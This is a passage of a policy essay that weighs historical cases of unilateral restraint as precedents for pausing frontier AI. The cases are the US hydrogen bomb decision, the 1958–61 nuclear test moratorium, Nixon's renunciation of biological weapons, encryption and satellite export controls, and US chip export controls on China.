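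York would have been wrong if Soviet scientists had used American restraint to speed up, but they could hardly have gone faster. In February 1950 the Soviet government wanted a test of a small Layer Cake by June 1952. At the end of 1951 it moved the date to March 1953, and the test took place in August 1953. The work had the highest political backing, and the difficulty was in the physics and engineering.

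The records give less support to York's theory about Mike. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, told Hirsch and Mathews that Mike's fallout could have revealed to Soviet scientists that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. British scientists had told him that they learned this from Soviet fallout that the United States had given them. But in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the historian David Holloway reviews Goncharov's work and finds evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. Beria reacted to the test by demanding every effort on the Layer Cake, the design they already had.

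Bravo had more effect. Goncharov writes that reports of the March 1954 explosion finally made it clear to Soviet scientists that the Americans had found an effective method, and that it had to involve two stages. That March and April, they worked out how to use radiation to compress the fuel. American testing therefore did help them, though later than York supposed. But Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich had already sketched a two-stage bomb in January 1954, using hot gas instead of radiation. Fuchs had also given Soviet intelligence an early version of the radiation idea in 1948, although nobody saw its importance then. Without the American tests, the Soviet scientists might have been delayed until 1957 or 1958, as York estimated, or they might have needed only a few extra months.

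York may also have been too confident about the American side. In a secret history written in 1952, Bethe called the Teller-Ulam design the result of "a series of accidents". One was the choice of a device for a 1951 test that a smaller programme might never have carried out. Without it, American scientists might have needed longer than York allowed. If a programme begun in August 1953 had taken twice as long as the real one, the first American superbomb would have come in early 1959, more than three years after the Soviet one. The United States would still have had its atomic bombs, which York and the committee considered enough to deter an attack, but a gap of three years would have been harder to defend to the public than one of five months. But Soviet scientists reached the same principle by a different route, so luck may have mattered less than Bethe thought.

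The United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests but not the research behind them. According to Holloway, it had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the test of August 1953. It had detected the 1949 atomic test only because a new long-range monitoring system was ready just in time. A committee chaired by Bethe analysed the fallout from the 1953 test and concluded that the device, the Layer Cake, was not a true hydrogen bomb. York's plan therefore had a workable warning system, but the warning would have come three and a half years after Moscow decided to build the weapon. If a rival secretly trained a stronger AI model, there would be no fallout to detect.

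Going ahead gave the United States a lead of about three years in the most powerful type of bomb. Goncharov claims that the Soviet Union had caught up by the end of 1955 and was ahead in some respects, for example in having been the first country to drop a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft. He helped to build that bomb, and he is comparing designs rather than arsenals. The American arsenal was far larger. Still, the lead was temporary, and based on York's figures, the United States would probably have given up little security by waiting.

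### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike hydrogen bomb test and first seek an agreement with Moscow to hold no more tests. He thought such an agreement would enforce itself, because everyone would know at once if a country broke it. The government tested Mike on schedule, three days before the presidential election. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building hydrogen bombs.

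The two governments did stop testing six years later. By then fallout from atmospheric tests had caused worldwide protests. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. Moscow therefore gave up little by making the offer, and Washington looked bad when it went ahead with its tests. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain, the third nuclear power, made the same offer.

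All three countries hurried to finish their tests first. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September and continued until 3 November, a few days after the talks opened. Together the three set off more than 100 nuclear explosions in 1958, more than in any earlier year. A pause with an announced starting date can therefore speed up the work it is meant to stop, at least for a while. An AI lab that expected a limit on training in six months would have a similar reason to start its largest training run early.

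After that, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost 34 months. They had no treaty and no inspections, only each side's statement that it would not test while the other refrained. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. The Geneva talks stalled, mainly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory to check tremors that might be underground tests. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960.

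The Soviet Union kept its side of the testing halt for longer than Sakharov's account of Stalin would suggest. Khrushchev had his own reasons to stop, including the hope of better relations with the West. The United States had by then carried out more than twice as many tests, so a halt on both sides tended to preserve the American advantage in test data. Laboratories in both countries kept designing weapons during the halt. Los Alamos also carried out 35 tiny experiments to check that bombs would not explode by accident. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and Eisenhower's government did not count them as tests.

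Relations had soured by summer 1961, when the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin. On 10 July, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*, Khrushchev told Sakharov to develop a 100-megaton bomb for tests due to begin in September. He wanted the greatest possible political effect, since a bomb of that size was almost useless to the armed forces. A Russian account on PRoAtom also dates the decision to July but credits the idea to a young physicist, Yuri Trutnev, and adds that Soviet leaders thought a shock would push the disarmament talks forward. Sakharov objected to new tests, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to those who understood it.

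The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it set off the first explosion on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests. The largest, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons, half that of the full design. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took until 25 April 1962 to begin a new series of atmospheric tests.

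The Soviet Union therefore chose both when to offer a halt and when to end it. It offered to stop when it had just finished testing, and it secretly prepared the next series while diplomats in Geneva were still discussing a ban. American monitoring stations easily detected the explosions but could not detect a decision to break the moratorium, and President John F. Kennedy's government had at most a couple of days' notice. The Soviet Union gained nearly eight months of atmospheric testing before the United States could do the same.

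That advantage did not change the military balance. The United States had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union in 1961, and its own tests the next year offset much of the Soviet gain. Much of the American delay in resuming tests came from letting test crews and equipment run down. When the three governments signed a treaty in 1963, the American military supported it only on the condition that the country stay ready to resume testing. A lab or country that pauses AI development could likewise limit its losses by keeping its staff and computers ready, although this would make a rival less sure that the pause was sincere.

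The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The signatories avoided the question of inspections by banning only tests they could already detect from a distance. Sakharov helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept the American proposal for a limited ban, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The arms race continued with underground tests, but the ban on atmospheric tests held.

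### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had developed biological weapons since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same. He announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

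The decision followed a policy review that Nixon had ordered that spring. Officials considered the weapons slow to take effect, dependent on the weather and hard to control, since an epidemic might spread to allies or back to the country that started it. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Some advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that American research could harm American security by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also wanted a popular disarmament measure during protests over the Vietnam War.

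The biological weapons had military value. In secret trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the American military had found that germs sprayed from aircraft could cover very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to make such weapons. Nixon judged that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without them. Giving them up was therefore easier than pausing AI would be, because AI companies and their governments regard frontier models as extremely valuable and have no substitute for them.

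An international ban followed quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them for weapons it had already decided it didn't need. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

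### The Soviet programme after the convention

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

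American restraint did not create this programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the most detailed history of it. The book traces Soviet work back to the 1920s, well before the American programme began, and dates the modern phase from about 1970. Part of the impetus came from scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, who persuaded Soviet leaders that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind the West in it. Western civilian research therefore gave the Soviet military a reason to expand that was unrelated to Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons.

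It is harder to tell whether the renunciation encouraged the expansion. Soviet planners could have seen a chance to be the only power with modern biological weapons if they believed Nixon, or a need to keep up with a secret American programme if they didn't. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after he emigrated that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991, more than 20 years after the renunciation, and found no weapons programme there. He may have wanted to justify his own work, but his account suggests that some of the people who ran the Soviet programme sincerely thought they were still competing with an American one.

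American intelligence may have contributed to that belief. Around the time of the renunciation, it used double agents to give Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that this helped convince Soviet leaders that the United States was secretly continuing the programme it had in fact given up. Leitenberg and Zilinskas devote a chapter to the subject, but the Soviet records that might show how much the deception mattered are still closed.

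Nixon's decision probably made little difference to the size of the Soviet effort. The programme was already four decades old and had its own institutes, scientists and military backers. If the United States had kept its weapons, these people could have cited a real American programme when they asked for money. They may have valued the work more once they thought they had no competitor, but no one has produced a document that shows this.

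Washington could see very little of this. A biological weapons factory can look like a vaccine plant, and developing the weapons requires no test as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion. The clearest sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

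In this case, the rival that continued its program was less careful. The Soviet Union accidentally released anthrax on its own citizens and lied about the cause, which made it harder for doctors to treat them. But the United States could not have prevented the accident by making anthrax weapons too. It is also unclear what the American military lost by giving them up, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. The greater danger was that Americans would be poorly protected against a biological attack. Better vaccines and intelligence would have reduced that danger, and Nixon's decision allowed both.

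## Export controls on encryption and satellites

American leaders had to guess what the Soviet Union was doing in secret, but companies sell encryption software and satellites openly, so when the United States restricted its own exporters, researchers could count rival products and follow market shares. In the 1990s the government limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. From 1999 it regulated exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Neither policy was a pause, because American companies could still develop both products and sell them at home. But both policies gave foreign customers a reason to buy from foreign rivals instead.

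### Key length as the limit

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible one. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tested a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would take it far longer than the age of the universe.

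Until 1996, encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the US Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year, the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop versions with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

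The controls had two purposes, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes it harder to spy on foreign communications, and to give the government some influence over what American companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to listen in. The existence of strong foreign products therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed, since they could still have delayed the spread of strong encryption.

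### The surveys of foreign products

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), from George Washington University, is the best-known count of such products. It updated a survey that some of the researchers had run since 1993. They appealed for information on internet mailing lists and spent three weeks searching the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. The researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones.

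Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study, and two of the five researchers worked for an American company that sold encryption software. A count of products also does not measure sales, so an obscure Estonian program counts as much as a web browser with millions of users.

Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise for a different debate, over whether Congress should force companies to give the police a secret way to read encrypted data. They invited submissions through a blog and newsletter with more than 250,000 readers, then searched app stores and online lists. They found 865 products from 55 countries. At least 546 were foreign, and 44% of those were free. They saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign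 products, but they did not test the software.

Neither survey was complete, and very few of the 1999 products were still on the market in 2016, but comparing the surveys gives a rough check on how much the controls mattered. If the controls had been the main reason for the foreign products, the American share should have risen after the government relaxed the rules in 2000. As of December 1997, American developers made 963 of the 1,619 products in the earlier survey (59%). In 2016 they made 304 of 865 (35%). The methods differed too much for the size of the fall to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the American share rose. Schneier and colleagues point to other reasons for foreign growth, such as the spread of computer science courses and of ready-made encryption code.

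### Products that the controls created

The foreign products gave buyers abroad an alternative to weakened American software, but most would probably have existed anyway, because people outside the United States already knew how to make them. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away from the United States". Swiss researchers had developed IDEA, a widely used algorithm with a 128-bit key. When the US government asked for candidates to replace DES in 1997, 10 of the 15 submissions came from abroad, and it eventually chose a foreign design.

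Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a business that owed its growth to the controls. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in the browsers Netscape and Microsoft exported. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, according to a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but the controls had given Brokat a way into the much larger market for electronic commerce. American companies therefore lost sales of products that the rules were never meant to restrict.

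Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program used mainly to add 128-bit encryption to American browsers that export controls limited to 40 bits. Few people would have needed it without the controls. Other foreign companies used the rules in their advertising. JCP, a British firm, called American exports "crippled" and told customers that amateurs had broken an export-strength key in 56 hours.

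Some American companies moved part of the work abroad. PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it overseas so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. The jobs and skills were then outside the United States, but the profits still went to American owners. Software teams can also move later and for other reasons. Silent Circle, a maker of secure phones and messaging software, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. That year the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free encryption program, abandoned it, and groups in France, Germany and Tanzania continued working on copies of the code.

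The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose products. A German bank could buy strong encryption from Brokat, but a person who used the browser on a new computer got only 40-bit encryption. Nobody has measured how long this delay lasted or how much intelligence it yielded.

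The suppliers who gained offered their customers better protection, so they were not less careful in the usual sense. From the US government's point of view, they were worse because it had no influence over them.

### Why the government relaxed the encryption rules

The administration announced looser rules in September 1999 and published them on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the new policy relied on government review of products before sale and on reports after export. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

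Foreign competition was one of several pressures to loosen the export rules. In 1998 the advisory committee called the harm to American industry "palpable", because many business customers would not buy software without good encryption. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes bills in Congress to loosen the rules and lawsuits challenging the rules on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Online shopping and banking were also growing quickly, which made weak encryption a danger to Americans' business abroad.

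### Satellites on the munitions list

The tighter rules on satellites began with the 1996 failure of a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. American companies had been sending some satellites to China for launch, and an insurance broker wanted to know the cause of the failure before it would arrange cover for further launches. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, joined a committee that reviewed the Chinese investigation and pointed out other possible faults. The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. Because rockets and ballistic missiles use similar technology, members of Congress feared that this advice would improve Chinese missiles.

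In 1996, the government moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. Congress passed a law in 1998 to move them back, with effect from 15 March 1999. Satellite makers then came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which required them to get the State Department's permission to export a satellite or share technical details with foreign customers and suppliers. Even a foreign company that used an American part in its satellite needed permission to send the finished satellite to another country.

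The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) reported that no other country with a space industry treated all commercial satellites as munitions or controlled re-exports in this way. For China, the rules amounted to a ban. Sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square massacre already required a presidential waiver for each launch of an American satellite there, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that a president last granted one in 1998.

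### How much of the market American companies lost

Between 1995 and 1999, American manufacturers won 75% of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. In the first seven months of 2000 they won 38%, according to Via Satellite (2000). Customers order few of these satellites each year, however, so a few orders can change the share considerably.

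The most thorough government study was the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which combined market data with a survey answered by 202 space companies and business units. It found a decline on every measure:

| US share of | Before the change (1994–98) | Transition (1999–2001) | After (2002–06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
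| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

Europe's share of commercial communications satellites rose from 9% to 23% over the same period. But part of the American decline had nothing to do with export rules. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for large low-orbit fleets such as Iridium and Globalstar, and that work then ended. The laboratory found that the American share fell by 19 percentage points, or by 10 when it left out low-orbit satellites.

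The companies surveyed said the rules had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year, mainly because licences took so long. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of applications. Over roughly the same years, American satellite makers' annual revenue was $2.4 billion lower than in the late 1990s. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the reported losses would explain only about a quarter of that fall. The true effect may be larger, since a company can't count the customers who never asked it for a bid. A trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Spaceflight Now, which is more than three times as much per year.

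The Air Force Research Laboratory also named other causes. Some foreign governments wanted their own space industries and preferred to buy from them, and some foreign products were cheaper or better. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) adds the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar. It also points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the fall in revenue between 1999 and 2001 therefore reflects orders placed before the rules changed. This is a strong objection to the revenue figures, but it doesn't apply to the sharp fall in new contracts in 2000.

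The lost share also came back. In 2011 William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, called it "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*. Two years later American companies had 69% of world satellite manufacturing revenue, according to Hoffner, although satellites were still on the munitions list. They might have done better under looser rules. The revenue figures also include satellites for governments, so a few expensive American military satellites could raise the share even if no foreign customers returned. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that the controls permanently damaged American satellite makers as a group.

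### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said contained no parts subject to American export controls. Customers could send them to China, where a launch cost less than in the West. The Space Review called Alcatel by far the greatest beneficiary of the American policy and reported that its market share had grown from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. But its first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005, so these satellites can explain the growth only if market share was measured by orders.

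An unnamed source told Time for *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* that from 2002 European governments encouraged companies to rely less on American suppliers, for both security and commercial reasons. Some American companies told the Air Force laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European firms to find parts outside the United States and had paid for the development of substitutes.

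The ITAR-free satellite was a small success. Alcatel's space business, which became part of Thales Alenia Space, was the only Western builder to offer one. According to SpaceNews, it built about half a dozen satellites and electronics payloads for launch on Long March rockets in a decade. The State Department began investigating the satellite in 2008 and found that it had always contained American parts, which suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had supplied without the necessary licences. The department also added components to its list. In 2013 Thales Alenia could no longer send Turkmenistan's first communications satellite to China, so it booked a launch with the American company SpaceX instead.

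The makers of parts may have suffered more lasting harm than the makers of whole satellites, because loosening the rules would not remove the foreign competitors they had gained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organisations, of which 995 used the export control system. They reported between $988 million and $2 billion in lost sales opportunities from 2009 to 2012. The controls had led foreign customers to avoid American parts or redesign products without them, according to 257 respondents, and 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. One respondent called itself "the supplier of last choice". Another said that European customers had asked local firms to design similar parts, which those firms then sold in the United States too.

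Only 19 respondents said they had moved production or research abroad because of the controls. Foreign companies mostly gained by building up their own capacity, not by taking over American factories or laboratories. All these answers come from organisations that stood to benefit from looser rules, and none shows what foreign companies would have done without the controls.

### The 2012 law

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State, the two most concerned with security, wanted the rules changed. They told Congress that strict controls on ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites brought no noticeable security benefit, because foreign companies sold equivalents. The controls could harm security, since the government learned less about other countries' space programmes when those countries stopped buying American parts. The controls also wasted effort. In 2011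 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7% of them without conditions.

Only Congress could fix this, because the 1998 law had taken the decision away from the president. Congress returned that power in a defence bill passed at the end of 2012, and most commercial satellites moved back to Commerce Department control in November 2014. A foreign company could then normally re-export a satellite without a new licence if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value.

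The change did not extend to China. Under the departments' plan, a European satellite with a single American connector designed for satellites would still need a licence to go there, and the government would normally refuse it. Hoffner argues that keeping this ban made the reform politically possible, but notes that the ban also removed much of the benefit for customers who wanted ITAR-free satellites so they could launch them in China.

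### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls were meant to limit the Long March rocket's commercial use and thereby hold back Chinese missile development. They did take away most of the rocket's foreign business. Chinese rockets had made 7 of the 21 launches for Iridium's first fleet in the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2003 that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. The half-dozen launches for Thales Alenia replaced only part of the lost business.

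China's rockets improved despite the export rules. De Selding concludes in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* that the rules did not slow the rockets' development at all but stunted China's growth as an exporter of launches. The designers had plenty of work because the Chinese government wanted rockets for its astronauts and for its own communications, navigation and science satellites. SpaceNews reported that by 2013 insurers charged only slightly more to cover a launch on China's Long March than one on Europe's Ariane 5.

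*How Innovative Is China’s Space Industry?* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, finds that China's space industry is catching up with America's. It considers China ahead in satellite navigation and in several kinds of Earth observation. In 2025 China carried out 28% of the world's launches but put up only 8% of the satellites, largely because American companies had reusable rockets in service and China did not. ITIF also says that China began developing its own space station in response to a 2011 law that barred American space agencies from working with China. But China launched a prototype station only months after that law, so the project must already have been well under way.

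De Selding's "completely" may still be too strong. Foreign launches would have brought China money and contact with Western engineers, and the review of the 1996 failure suggests how valuable a single exchange could be. Without the ban, Chinese rockets might have become reliable a few years sooner. Hoffner says the ban's effect on China's pace still needs research.

### What made substitution easy or hard

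Foreign companies could replace American encryption quickly because the knowledge was public. Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that others can look for weaknesses, and a competent programmer anywhere can turn a published algorithm into a product. Much of what a satellite maker or rocket builder knows, by contrast, comes from experience. The Departments of Defense and State thought that expert advice could help a country more than taking apart a satellite, so they wanted to keep strict controls on technical help with launches even as they loosened those on satellites.

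Cost made a difference too. A few volunteers can write an encryption program and give it away, but a geostationary satellite requires a large investment before the first sale. Even with help from their governments, European companies took years to replace American parts. There were also far fewer satellite suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues listed 512 foreign firms that made or distributed encryption products, while a customer who wanted a Western satellite without American parts had one choice.

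That one supplier still depended on American parts, so Washington could stop its sales to China more than ten years after the rules changed. It had no such leverage over a German or Finnish software company. Frontier AI is more like satellites. It is expensive, few developers can build it, and it depends on American technology, since Chinese labs still want American chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them as easily as they copied TrueCrypt.

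## Chip export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow Chinese AI. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers, much as the satellite rules helped some European suppliers. Amodei and others want to use the controls as the main tool to protect the American lead during a slowdown. The controls can protect that lead only while China cannot make enough good chips of its own.

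### From the A100 ban to the rule on rented chips

McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, and 80,000 Hours describe most of the steps in this chronology:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The US and Dutch governments begin blocking sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2022 | Washington bans exports to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, or more so |
| December 2024 | Washington bans sales of the fast memory that AI chips need |
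| 2025 | Washington bans Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that it had allowed China to buy, then permits it again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies in data centres abroad |

The two reversals did not bring Nvidia's Chinese customers back. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that during the H20 ban, Nvidia's sales of the chip fell by $4 billion in a quarter, and it sold none in China. When Washington allowed sales again, Beijing kept the chip out. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to get permission to buy a better chip. But after Washington approved the H200, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it too, to protect China's own chip industry. ServerNews'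 *Глава Huawei* reports that by autumn 2026 Nvidia was shipping only small batches of H200s to China, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

Chinese companies could still use better chips by renting them, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

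The Commerce Department introduced a new rule on 16 November, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to reports that the department had ignored chip smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, with exceptions for American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre has already installed, if it starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators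 that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Officials will decide case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on how many licences they grant.

Enforcement has been uneven. In the largest known breach, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made about 3 million pieces of chip silicon that reached Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, through a front company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that this silicon gave China as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than smugglers had supplied. This year Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. But pressure on other countries can work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore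 fell by about 80%.

### Machines, memory and yield

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. Chinese companies struggle to make either in large quantities, according to a study of Huawei by Epoch AI.

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print a single layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030, because China will probably not have its own version of ASML's best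 machines before then.

Memory currently limits Chinese AI chip production more than logic dies do. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic die so that data can move quickly between them. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before the American ban took effect, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei makes this year contain Chinese HBM, and half use a slower kind of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could make more than enough logic dies for Huawei, so more logic die factories would not help much until the memory supply improves.

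People disagree about how soon that will happen. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one product generation behind in HBM and says that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is already shipping its version of a type that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that CXMT's version was still in early trial production and that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Even if China's designs are only one generation behind, its companies could still need years to produce them in the millions.

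The third difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on the silicon with density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−DA), so doubling the area squares the yield. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

This is probably why Huawei switched to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the phone example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. But smaller dies have less room for circuits, and by McGuire's measure the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

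### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

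McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, reached similar figures a year earlier. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, he put its output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI used a different method, adding up each of Huawei's sources of memory, so the agreement between the two estimates is fairly strong evidence.

Neither company accounts for all of its country's AI chips. Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. In the US, Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The comparison also measures raw calculating speed, which matters most for training. Running a finished model depends more on how fast memory supplies data, where Huawei is less far behind.

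Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and it plans to link 8,192 in a single system this year. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area but says the company has not published the figures needed to judge how well such a system works. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

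China would have far less computing power without American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. The November rule could lower that share, since rented chips made up nearly a quarter of China's supply before the rule took effect.

### Shortages at Chinese labs

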